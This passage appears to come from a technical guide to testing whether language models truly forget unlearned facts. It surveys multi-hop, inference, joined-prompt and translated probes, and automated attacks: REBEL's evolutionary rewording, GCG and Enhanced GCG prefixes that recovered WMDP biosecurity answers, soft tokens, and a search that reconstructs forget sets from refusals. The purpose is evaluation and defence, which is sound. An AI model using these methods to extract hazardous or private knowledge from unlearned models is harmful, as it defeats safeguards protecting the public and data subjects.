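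Testers should use more than one score to decide whether a model has forgotten the answer to a plain question. After DPO with retain training, the model's written answers overlapped with the right ones slightly less than the retain-only model's did (a ROUGE score of 37 against 40), so by that measure it had forgotten the authors. But it still gave the right answers a probability of 87%. If it later answered rephrased questions correctly, it might be using knowledge it had never lost.

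The Harry Potter results have the same problem. After gradient ascent, LLaMA2-7B's written answers scored 93.5 for overlap on the original questions and 93.1 on the rephrased ones. The comparison model in this part of UGBench is also a weak substitute for a true retain-only model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it without the 50 questions meant to be forgotten, but LLaMA2-7B had almost certainly read a lot about Harry Potter in pretraining. So the test measures whether a method can undo fine-tuning on the questions rather than whether it can make the model forget the books.

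On the ZsRE questions, LLaMA2-7B after gradient ascent gave the right answer a probability of 70% for reversed questions, 83% for aliases and 91% for one-hop inference. NPO's results were within two points of these. The differences may not mean that inference is harder to block than reversal, because the ZsRE results leave out the plain questions and the differences could have existed before unlearning. The comparison model also has the same scores, to two decimal places, for the alias and reversed questions. This is unlikely for two different sets of questions, so one row may be a copying error.

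### Chains of facts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, tested whether a model that has unlearned one fact in a chain can still answer a question about the whole chain. They describe their study as the first on the subject. One of their examples is "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", asked after the model has unlearned who Tesla's CEO is. They took questions from MQuAKE, a model-editing dataset with chains of two to four facts, and made Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini unlearn about 5% of the single facts. They counted a question as answered if the model's top prediction was correct.

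With NPO and retain training, Llama's score on plain questions about the unlearned facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. On multi-hop questions that depended on those facts, it fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. The model still answered two thirds of the plain questions correctly, so many of its correct multi-hop answers may have relied on facts it had never forgotten.

Phi is a better test because its score on the plain questions fell further, from 89.1% to 36.6%. Its score on multi-hop questions that involve an unlearned fact rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. Its score on those with no unlearned facts also rose, from 81.5% to 90.2%, so the retain training seems to have made the model better at multi-hop questions generally. After unlearning, the two scores were less than two points apart, which suggests that unlearning a fact in the chain made very little difference.

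Phi's written answers give a less clear result. Their overlap with the right answers fell from 52.6 to 26.9 on chains with a forgotten link, but it also fell from 53.8 to 31.9 on retained chains, so most of the loss was general damage. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the forget set, multi-hop scores similarly fell on both kinds of chain.

A model can sometimes answer a chain question without knowing one of the facts in the chain. Pretraining text may mention that Mary Wollstonecraft's daughter wrote *Frankenstein* without naming the daughter, and a model could learn to connect the book directly with Wollstonecraft. Testing a model trained only on the retain set would show how often such shortcuts work.

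In August 2026, Qian and colleagues extended the test to six patterns of reasoning, six unlearning methods, and three models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. They used facts from MQuAKE and from the Harry Potter books. Two of the patterns are the ordinary chain and the alias. In the others, the model has to

- apply a general rule to a particular case,
- find what satisfies several conditions at once,
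- eliminate candidates until one remains, or
- reason backwards from a consequence that did not occur.

Their score, forget quality, is one minus the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the base model's. If unlearning cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75%. TOFU uses the same name for an unrelated measure, a p-value.

NPO was weaker against elimination and backward reasoning than against chains of the kind that Choi and colleagues used. On Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality was 72% on plain questions and 61% on chains, but 31% on elimination and 27% on backward reasoning. Other methods had different weak points. RMU, with the same model, scored 22% on plain questions and 81% on elimination. A test with only one kind of inference could therefore rank two methods in the wrong order.

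A model can sometimes answer an elimination question without knowing the forgotten fact, which may explain some of these questions' apparent difficulty. Suppose a question states that Bram Stoker, Mary Shelley and H. G. Wells wrote *Dracula*, *Frankenstein* and *The Time Machine*, in some order, and asks who wrote *Frankenstein*. A model that knows who wrote the other two books can work out the answer even if it has never heard of Mary Shelley. The question is in scope because its answer depends on the forgotten fact, but a correct answer is not necessarily a leak.

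Some forget-quality scores were negative, meaning that accuracy rose after unlearning. One method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set, scored −55% on rule-application questions with Llama. The method did not supply the missing facts, so accuracy on these questions must partly reflect something else, perhaps how well the model handles their form.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers to questions on which unlearning had apparently succeeded. They sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely one, repeated key words from the question, or stored the weights at lower precision. Across all models and methods, the recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for plain ones in 40 of 54 comparisons and lower in 12. For gradient ascent on Llama, for example, sampling recovered 56% of the multi-hop answers and 42% of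 the plain ones. Many of the other differences were only a few points, and for the attention-shifting method on Llama, all three forms of recovery had higher rates on plain questions.

They infer that unlearning mostly blocks direct retrieval of a fact and leaves the deeper relations in place. That may be right, but multi-hop answers can also be easier to guess. They ask, for example, on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The forgotten link is France, but a model could guess the answer, Europe, from the name alone. Without a retain-only model for comparison, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the model recovered knowledge or guessed luckily.

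### Facts that follow from other facts

In a chain question, the forgotten fact is one of the steps towards the answer. The forgotten fact can also be a conclusion that someone can infer from facts the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, a reader can infer that it is a volcano. The inference isn't strictly valid, since meteorites also form craters, but it makes the right answer likely.

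To measure this, they chose 200 facts that each of two models had learned, from a large public database of facts about people, places and organizations. For each forgotten fact, they searched for related facts that the unlearned model still rated as true, starting from the subject and following up to three links. At each step, they asked the model whether a candidate fact was true, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", and kept the fact if the model answered "yes" with enough confidence. The threshold was low enough to include facts for which the model's confidence was split evenly between "yes" and one other option.

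They then gave the collected facts to OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge and asked it to rate, from 0 to 5, how confidently the forgotten fact could be inferred using only those facts. Effectiveness is the average proportional fall in the judge's score, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

One of the 200 facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was no longer confident of this when asked directly, but it retained the facts that B+H Architects was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these. These two facts make the conclusion plausible but don't prove it, because a company may own buildings that its best-known architects did not design.

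Wei and colleagues compared this score with a direct score, based only on the forgotten fact and the model's confidence in it. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower once the judge saw the related facts. Some of the largest drops mean little because the model had hardly forgotten anything even by the direct score. When NPO unlearned the facts as plain sentences in Llama-3-8B, for example, the score fell by 94%, but only from 0.18 to 0.01. None of the ten runs of this kind on Llama had a direct score above 0.22.

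A run in which NPO unlearned the facts as multiple-choice questions is more informative. The direct score was 0.69, and including the related facts lowered it to 0.59, so related knowledge did make forgetting about 15% less complete in that run. 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Some other runs had a smaller gap because they had damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. SCRUB trains the model to stay close to the base model on retained facts and to diverge from it on forgotten ones. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.96 directly and 0.94 with related facts, but changed about 39% of the neighbouring answers.

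The judge's scores seem reasonably reliable. They correlated strongly with the ratings of three PhD students on 50 facts, with some of the supporting evidence hidden at random. When the students gave a lower rating than the judge, they had often missed a path through a set of 50 to 100 related facts, and when the judge gave the lower rating, it had usually missed an inference with several steps.

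As with Prince William's parentage, such an inference is not a leak if a model trained only on the retained data would support it equally well. A model trained without the sentence about B+H Architects would still have learned who owns Brookfield Place. If the purpose was to stop anyone from working out who designed the building, the forget set was too narrow.

In this experiment, the unlearned model only answered yes-or-no questions, and o4-mini drew the conclusion from its answers. This fairly represents an adversary who can ask many questions and think about the answers, but it doesn't measure how often the unlearned model would itself state the fact. Measuring that requires asking the model directly and letting it write out its reasoning.

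### Forgotten and retained content in one prompt

People often ask about several things at once, so an unlearned model may have to forget and remember in the same reply. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this with BLUR, a benchmark unrelated to the BLUR-NPO method despite its name. They joined questions about forgotten subjects to questions about retained ones. For example, one prompt combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*.

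Hu and colleagues measured how much of the base model's answer to the retained question survived in the unlearned model's reply. In the Harry Potter test, this overlap after gradient ascent was 0.31 when they asked the retained question alone and 0.14 when it followed the forgotten one. For NPO it fell from 0.30 to 0.15, and in a test about famous people from 0.19 to 0.05. They did not report this overlap for the base model's replies to the joined questions. A model answering two questions may write less about each, so some of the fall could come from the two-question format.

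BLUR shows a cost of unlearning, but its scores for joined prompts don't show whether the forgotten half leaked. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, measured both halves. They took Llama-2-7B after it had unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors and paired forgotten questions with retained ones in both orders. Let R be the average score for the retained answers and F the average for the forgotten ones. Their measure of how well the model separates the two is

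SEPS = max(R − F, 0),

which is 1 if the model answers every retained question perfectly and reveals nothing about the forgotten ones.

Good results on single questions did not carry over to SEPS. One method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the answers it should forget, and adds ordinary training on the ones it should retain. On the task of forgetting two authors, this method scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for usefulness on single questions, but only 0.04 on SEPS. The best SEPS score on this task among the ten methods compared was 0.28.

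A low SEPS score has two possible causes. After methods that only push the model away from the right answers, such as gradient ascent and NPO, answers to retained questions became about as bad as answers to forgotten ones, which is over-forgetting and not a new leak. Models trained to refuse failed in a more worrying way. When Jeung and colleagues put two forgotten questions in one prompt, these models answered the first more accurately than when it was asked alone, apparently because the training had tied refusal to prompts with a single question.

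A tester should ask each forgotten question alone, paired with a retained question, and paired with another forgotten one. The tester should also vary the order within each pair and score the two answers separately. A single overlap score for the whole reply could fall because the model lost the retained answer, hiding that it revealed the forgotten one.

### The same question in another language

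Translated questions are among the easiest hard questions to write, but there is little evidence about how often they make a model leak what it was meant to forget. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that unlearning does not transfer well between languages, and warn that languages with little training text may be a weak point. Qian and colleagues wrote their questions mainly in English and name leaks across languages as an open problem. RWKU, a benchmark on forgetting 200 famous people, includes questions in other languages. But according to *SHRED* (2026), the usual score averages them with eight other kinds of prompt, including role-play and reversed questions, so the score cannot show whether translation by itself causes leaks.

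Unlearning done in English may not carry over to other languages. If a method trains a model to refuse English questions about an author, a German question may not trigger the refusal, even though the model learned about the author from English text. A method that lowers the probability of particular answer tokens may also fail when the answer has different tokens in the other language. This matters more for a genre, an occupation or a name in another script than for "Mary Shelley", which is the same in German. A translated test should therefore include facts whose answers change with the language.

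A fluent speaker should check the translations. The scoring has to accept a correct answer in either the question's language or English, since models sometimes reply in English to questions in other languages. The tester should also ask the base and retain-only models the translated questions, and report the results for each language separately.

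## Searching for adversarial inputs automatically

A program can search automatically for adversarial in-scope examples that a tester would not have thought of. For a question about a forgotten fact, the problem is to

maximize E[ℓ(y, a)] over all x in X,

where X is the set of allowed inputs, y is the unlearned model's reply to input x, a is the forgotten answer, and ℓ is a leak score from 0 (the reply reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals the whole answer). E is the average over the model's random sampling.

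The allowed set might contain only questions in ordinary English, or any string of up to 100 tokens, or lists of numbers that nobody could type. It should exclude inputs that contain the answer, because a model can repeat a fact it has just read. A second model can produce the leak score from the text of the reply alone. The probability of the right answer is a more precise score, but it requires access to the unlearned model's probabilities. Some searches also require the model's weights, because they use gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in the input. The budget limits the number of inputs or the computing time.

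| Search | What it varies | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase sampling | The wording of the question | Text |
| Evolutionary search | The wording and framing, using feedback | Text, or probabilities for multiple-choice questions |
| Gradient-guided search | The tokens of a prefix | Weights |
| Continuous search | The vectors that represent tokens | Weights |

### Sampling paraphrases

In the simplest search, a language model rewords a question in many ways, and the tester tries each version on the unlearned model. Patil, Hase and Bansal use this method on edited facts. The result of one attempt does not affect the next.

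Sampling paraphrases independently makes the search inefficient, but even a run with no leaks puts an upper limit on the leak rate. If a share p of the paraphrases leak the fact, the chance that n paraphrases all reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no leak in 300 paraphrases can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such paraphrases leak, and for larger n the limit is roughly 3/n. This limit applies only to the kinds of paraphrase that the generator writes, so if it never frames a question as a diary entry, the leak rate for diary entries remains unknown.

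If only one paraphrase in 10,000 has the right wording, a search needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. Feedback from failed attempts can shorten the search.

### A second model that revises the questions

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that uses one language model to write questions and another to judge the replies. Both are copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each forgotten fact, the search works as follows.

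1. The program puts the plain question to the unlearned model and stops if the reply leaks the answer.
2. The attacker model writes 1,500 variants of the question. It sees the right answer but has instructions not to include it.
3. The unlearned model answers each variant. The judge compares each reply with the right answer, gives it a leak score between 0 and 1, and decides whether it counts as a leak. The first leak ends the search.
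4. If there is no leak, the program keeps the 20 variants with the highest scores.
5. The attacker model writes 80 new versions of each. It changes the approach completely if the score was low, keeps the main idea if it was middling, and only polishes the wording if it was high.
6. The program repeats the scoring and selection, with smaller numbers each time, for up to five rounds.

The later rounds start from 12, 8 and 5 variants and produce 50, 40 and 40 new versions of each. The full budget is therefore 1,500 + 1,600 + 600 + 320 + 200 = 4,220 inputs per fact, or nearly 1.7 million for TOFU's 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors.

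The program doesn't need a judge for WMDP's multiple-choice questions, because the leak score is the probability of the correct option. The search succeeds when this option becomes the most likely of the four. The attacker model also receives the probabilities of the wrong options, so it can try to lower the highest one.

Rybak and colleagues tested TOFU on a Llama model with one billion weights, and 100 of WMDP's biosecurity questions on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of questions each approach succeeded on. In the column for 1,000 draws, the model had 1,000 independent attempts with no feedback between them. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the comparison to the base model. AltPO trains the model to prefer a different plausible answer, and the two Idk methods train it to answer "I don't know". UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for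 the tokens to forget.

| Method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, 1,000 draws | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, plain question | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 | – | – |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 | – | – |
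| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 31 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 85 |

REBEL had about four times as many attempts as the search without feedback, but this probably doesn't explain most of its advantage on TOFU, because doubling the number of draws from 500 to 1,000 added at most four percentage points for any method. The variety of the questions may matter more than evolving them. In a smaller experiment with SimNPO, a schedule with many variants and few rounds succeeded on 47.5% of questions, and one with few variants and many rounds succeeded on 51%. Most of the successes came in the early rounds.

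REBEL succeeded more often against SimNPO on TOFU but more often against NPO on WMDP. The usual forgetting scores would not have predicted this, because NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on both question sets. On WMDP, they also recovered at similar rates during brief retraining.

Rybak and colleagues did not run the same search on a retain-only model, so the success rates do not measure the share of facts that survived unlearning. If a model that never saw the biographies guesses an author's genre correctly on one variant in a thousand, and the guesses are independent, it has about a 98.5% chance of at least one correct guess in 4,220 attempts. In one published success on TOFU, the unlearned model could not name a fictitious author's genre, but correctly answered *Star Wars* when asked which "universe" he writes about. The model may have remembered the biography, but the reworded question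 also makes *Star Wars* an easy guess.

WMDP results are even harder to interpret. The 25% expected from guessing applies to one attempt per question, while REBEL counts a success if any of thousands of rewordings makes the correct letter the most likely. Some rewordings also change the question. In one published example, the original asks whether a procedure could work and the reworded version asks whether it would work in every case, but the same letter still counts as correct.

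The attacker model does not always follow the instruction to leave out the answer. In another published example, the fact being tested is that a fictitious author grew up in Karachi, and the successful question mentions her childhood in Karachi. The target model had already named the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge missed it.

GradDiff's low success rate on TOFU may be a sign of damage to the model, since the published reply to a plain question consists of blank lines and quotation marks.

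### Searching for a prefix with gradients

Access to a model's weights lets a search use gradients to choose which tokens to change, instead of relying on trial and error. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a string of tokens attached to the question. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would most increase the probability of the desired answer, tries a selection of them, and keeps the best. The final string is often one that no person would write.

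In early tests, GCG did not work against RMU. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes this to gradients that are close to zero. RMU steers all text about the unwanted subject towards the same random vector, so changing a token hardly affects the later layers, and the gradients give GCG almost no information about which replacement to choose. The paper presents this as robustness, but it shows only that the search had no useful signal, and the knowledge might still be in the weights.

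In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) succeeded with a modified search called Enhanced GCG, which puts the string before the question instead of after it. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a prefix can change how the model represents the question, but a suffix cannot. The prefix is meant to keep the model from detecting the hazardous subject, because that detection triggers RMU's noise. Enhanced GCG also gives more weight to the loss on early tokens.

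Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, restate the method as a single objective. With the notation slightly expanded, the search looks for a prefix x that will

maximize (1/|D|) Σ log P(a_q | x‖q; M_U) + λ(x; D, M, M_U).

D is a small set of questions, q is one of them, and a_q is its answer. M is the base model, M_U is the unlearned model, and x‖q is the prefix followed by the question. The first term is the average log-probability of the right answers. The second term, λ, is larger when the unlearned model's internal states are closer to the base model's. It can guide the search even when changes to the prefix barely affect the probability of the answer. A single 100-token prefix must work for every question in D, whereas REBEL finds a different input for each question.

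Computing the second term requires the base model as well as the unlearned one. A developer has both, but an outsider may not. Łucki and colleagues suggest that an outsider could approximate the base model by fine-tuning the unlearned model until its protection disappears.

They tuned each prefix on six WMDP questions that the base model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not. The base model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 64.4%. The prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, and the NPO model's from 29.5% to 46.0%. For comparison, they had trained a third model only to refuse hazardous questions, and its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 49.0%. The prefix therefore recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost through RMU, 47% through NPO and 58% through refusal training.

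These figures depend on how the model has to answer. Feng and colleagues got the same 53.9% for the RMU model when they took the most likely of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote out. Łucki and colleagues had also noticed that the best prefixes did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. The prefix makes the right letter more likely, but there is much less evidence that it would help a user get an explanation. A 100-token prefix may also supply some of the answers itself, which the next section discusses.

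### Searching over continuous inputs

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table. A continuous search skips the table and chooses the numbers directly. These artificial inputs, called soft tokens, can take any value, so the search can adjust them in small steps, which is much easier than swapping one token for another.

The search is powerful enough to draw correct answers from a model that never learned them, so its success is weak evidence of what a model knows. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added soft tokens to TOFU questions and counted how many it took to make the model give the right answers. After each of seven unlearning methods, Llama-2-7B needed an average of between 3.06 and 3.40 tokens. It needed 2.95 when it had learned the biographies without any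 unlearning, and 3.07 when it had never seen them. None of the differences was statistically significant.

They then searched for soft tokens that would produce random strings of characters, which the model could not have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Ordinary tokens cannot do this because Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of only about 32,000 tokens, so one-token prompts can produce at most about that many different texts with greedy decoding. A soft token consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is ample room to encode a short text.

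A continuous search is more informative when the soft tokens are tested on new questions, because tokens tuned on one set of answers can't simply encode the answers to another. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), soft tokens tuned on some Harry Potter questions succeeded on 30.9% of those questions and 28.6% of new ones. The result on new questions is better evidence that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge.

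A similar experiment on TOFU is less convincing. Soft tokens raised the overlap with the right answers on new questions from 0.28 to 0.41, but Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 in Maini and colleagues' tests before it had seen any of the biographies. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and scoring, but most of the increase could come from making the model write ordinary answers again.

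Even a genuine recovery doesn't show that a user could get the information by typing a prompt. Most soft tokens don't correspond to any text, and replacing each one with the nearest real token may destroy the effect. Only someone who can run the model on their own computer, or has unusually deep access to it, can use soft tokens.

### How short a prompt can produce a text?

With ordinary tokens, a tester can ask how short a prompt can be and still produce a particular text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y for a model M as

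ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce y exactly with greedy decoding, and the bars denote length in tokens. They count a text as memorized if the ratio is greater than 1.

Suppose a sentence from a novel is 24 tokens long and a six-token prompt makes the model write it exactly. The ratio is at least 24/6 = 4. A prompt that quotes the sentence and asks the model to repeat it is longer than 24 tokens, so its ratio is below 1. The measure fails for texts that follow from a short instruction, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and Schwarzschild and colleagues leave these aside.

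The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If GCG finds a prompt that works, the search repeats with one token fewer. If GCG fails, the search adds five tokens and allows more steps. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio could be higher than the one it finds. A ratio above 1 is therefore evidence of memorization, but a ratio below 1 does not show that the model has forgotten the text.

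The controls support this interpretation. For Pythia models, the search compressed none of the 100 random token strings or the sentences from news articles published after the models' training. By contrast, Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations.

They also tracked a small model while using gradient ascent to make it unlearn some of the fictional authors in TOFU. After 16 steps, the model could not exactly reproduce any of the forgotten answers when asked the usual questions, but a considerable share were still compressible. The measure works better for long passages like these than for short facts, because for a two-token answer the search has to find a one-token prompt to reach a ratio above 1.

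### Finding out what a model was made to forget

All these searches start from a known fact or question. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that someone who doesn't know the forget set may be able to reconstruct its questions. Their method, Targeted Active Search, needs only the model's text replies and a collection of questions that the model should still answer. It looks for unusual refusals and doesn't try to recover the answers.

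The program extracts the names from the retained questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" It then combines names and templates and checks whether each reply looks like a refusal, using a list of typical phrases and a measure of similarity in meaning. After every reply, it updates its estimates of how informative each name and each template is. It gives less weight to a template that produces refusals for almost every name.

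At most 20% of the queries go to an initial survey. At least 70% then go to Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the range of plausible values for each name and template, and tests the combination with the highest draws. This favours promising candidates while still sometimes testing uncertain ones. The last 10% compare the leading names on the same templates. Finally, the program puts the identified name into every template and keeps the questions the model refuses to answer.

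Au and colleagues tested the search on three models and three unlearning methods: NPO, refusal training with DPO, and LUNAR, which steers activations towards those that occur when the model lacks the information to answer. They used three question sets: TOFU, DUSK, in which the forgotten and retained material overlap, and PISTOL, in which each question concerns a pair of names. A question counted as recovered if a judging model classified it as being on the same topic as a forgotten question.

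| Question set | Queries | Correct name or pair identified | Forgotten questions recovered | Share of proposed questions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 100% | 87% | 58% |

The TOFU search reportedly used only 0.6% of the 804,138 possible combinations of names and templates. This figure overstates its efficiency, because many of the 3,606 templates are rewordings of each other, and the program had first reduced them to 30. With 223 names, that leaves 6,690 combinations, so the search's 5,000 queries equal about three quarters of that number. A version that stopped once it had a clear leader needed 2,488 queries on average. An ordinary paying chatbot user could still make either number of queries.

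The identity of the forgotten subject can itself be sensitive. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers questions about the patient's other treatments but refuses this one, the refusal suggests the connection without stating it. A retain-only model would not leak the connection this way, because it would treat the question like similar ones.

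Keeping the forget set secret therefore offers limited protection, and a low score for leaked answers does not show that the questions are safe from recovery. After unlearning with NPO on PISTOL, the model's answers to forgotten questions shared no words with the right answers, but the search recovered 96% of the questions. An attacker could then try to recover the answers too, although the model's replies would be harder to judge without knowing the right answers.

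The search works only if the forgotten names appear in the retained questions and the model's response to forgotten questions is recognizable as a refusal, and these conditions may not hold. The search also becomes less reliable when the searcher doesn't know how many people the model has forgotten. When the models had forgotten two of TOFU's authors, the program always ranked both at the top, but for one pair it reported only one author in three of nine runs and three authors in two others.

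### Choosing a method and a budget

The right search depends on what users or attackers will be able to do with the model. If the developer will offer it only as a chatbot, paraphrase sampling and a search like REBEL come closest to the real risk. If the developer will publish the weights, the tester should add a gradient-guided search. This search can also be useful for a chatbot, because finding a prefix that recovers the forgotten material is a reason to look harder for ordinary questions that do the same. The tester should report the results of the two kinds of search in separate columns, since the first kind shows what users can get and the gradient-guided kind shows what someone with the weights can get.

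A tester can sensibly begin with paraphrases, which take little compute and give an estimated leak rate, and then run an adaptive search on the facts that did not leak. The tester should fix the number of inputs in advance and report how many facts leaked after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 4,000 inputs. If the number of leaked facts is still rising at the end, the tester used too few inputs to conclude much about the remaining facts. If it has stopped rising, that is only slightly more reassuring, because a different kind of search might still succeed, as Enhanced GCG did where GCG had failed. Feng and colleagues recommend also limiting how much information an input can carry.

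As with single questions, the tester should run the same search, with the same budget, on the retain-only model. The tester should also try the search on a model that clearly still has the knowledge, such as the base model trained to refuse. If the search cannot get the information out of that model, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting.

### Splitting the questions

A prefix meant to work on many questions should be tested on questions that were not used to design it. With 20 forgotten TOFU authors, the tester could tune prefixes on questions about six of them, use another four to choose the best prefix, and test that prefix once on the remaining ten. All questions about an author, including paraphrases and translations, should be in the same group. Otherwise, a prefix could include a detail from a tuning question that helps with a related test question. If the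 tester chose among prefixes by their results on the final group, that group would become part of the search.

The tuning group can be small. Łucki and colleagues used six questions out of 1,273, so those six could have changed the final score by at most half a percentage point, even if they were included in it. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, tuning on fewer questions improved the results on new ones. The test group should be larger, because with only 20 questions, one lucky answer changes the result by five percentage points.

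Searches such as REBEL tune a separate input for every question, so no unused questions are left for testing those inputs. The tester can instead run each successful input again with fresh random samples to see whether the leak recurs. The tester can also take the framing that worked for one fact, substitute the names from another, and try it without further search. If the model leaks the second fact too, the weakness is probably not specific to one question.

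## Telling recovered knowledge from a false alarm

When a question or a search produces a reply that is scored as a leak, the tester has to rule out four other explanations before counting the reply against the unlearned model.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The prompt supplied the answer | Look for the answer in the prompt, then give the same prompt to the retain-only model |
| The model guessed | Give the retain-only model the same questions and the same number of attempts |
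| The answer format gave it away | Reorder the options, show them without the question, or ask for a written answer |
| The judge made a mistake | Have a person grade a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's scores |

A retain-only model helps identify false alarms because a hint, a lucky guess, badly written answer options or a lenient judge can raise its score as much as the unlearned model's.

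### How often a model that never learned the facts appears to leak

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this control on TOFU, with Llama-3.1-8B and 20 fictitious authors to forget. The test used the original questions and indirect ones that leave out the author's name, such as a question about the career of the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. A reply counted as a leak only if it gave specific information that nobody could infer or guess from the question alone. GPT-4o judged each reply five times, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the percentage of replies judged to be leaks.

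| Model | Original questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.25 | 15.60 |
| Retain-only model | 23.75 | 3.60 |
| NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 |
| Prompt only | 58.50 | 22.35 |

The judge found leaks in almost a quarter of the answers from the retain-only model, which was never trained on the facts. For example, one question was about the inspiration a fictitious author drew from his home city, Baku. The correct answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain-only model's answer mentioned a rich history, a diverse culture and a lively atmosphere, which would fit most capital cities.

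NPO's rate of 3.15% on indirect questions is slightly below the retain-only model's, so it is no evidence of remaining knowledge. NPO also halved the model's score on questions about retained authors, so damage to the model may explain part of the low rate. RMU looks excellent on the original questions, but its rate of 14.55% on the indirect ones is four times the retain-only model's and close to the base model's. That is good evidence of a leak, although the rate looks modest by itself.

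### Answers that come from the prompt

A language model can use information in a prompt even if it never learned that information in training. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean putting forgotten knowledge back through the prompt. Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat gives the model enough to reason about tigers again, even if the model was retrained without any mention of them.

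Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from helping with certain tasks also needs to filter prompts and replies. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and they exclude requests to erase personal data. In a test of forgetting, the tiger answer is a false alarm because a retain-only model could give it from the same prompt. The developer may still have a safety problem, but better unlearning can't solve it.

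A model can reconstruct a concept made of common parts from a short definition in the prompt. But it cannot infer the occupation of a fictitious author's mother from general knowledge, so if a prompt reliably elicits that fact, either the prompt or the model's weights contain it. Arbitrary facts about invented people are therefore better material for adversarial tests than concepts that a model can work out.

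The most obvious case is a prompt that contains the answer, as when REBEL's attacker model mentioned Karachi in a question about where an author grew up. A text search for the answer and its synonyms will catch most of these. Prompts can also help less obviously. In Kim and colleagues' table, the prompt-only model leaked more than the base model on indirect questions. A likely reason is that its instruction to know nothing includes the author's name, which identifies the subject of a deliberately vague question.

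### Could a 100-token prefix contain the answers?

A prefix found by a gradient-guided search usually looks like nonsense, so nobody can check by reading it whether it contains any answers. Feng and colleagues therefore estimated how much it could contain. Their target was the single Enhanced GCG prefix with which Łucki and colleagues got the RMU model to 53.9% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Stating the answer to a four-option question takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For about 1,300 questions at 55% accuracy, Feng and colleagues calculate

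1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a prefix of 100 tokens can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prefix is therefore just large enough to contain the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prefix reactivated knowledge still in the model or supplied the knowledge itself.

The first figure is too high, because it charges for answers that a model would get right by guessing. By the same formula, 25% accuracy would cost 650 bits, but it costs nothing. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the least information that raises average accuracy to a is

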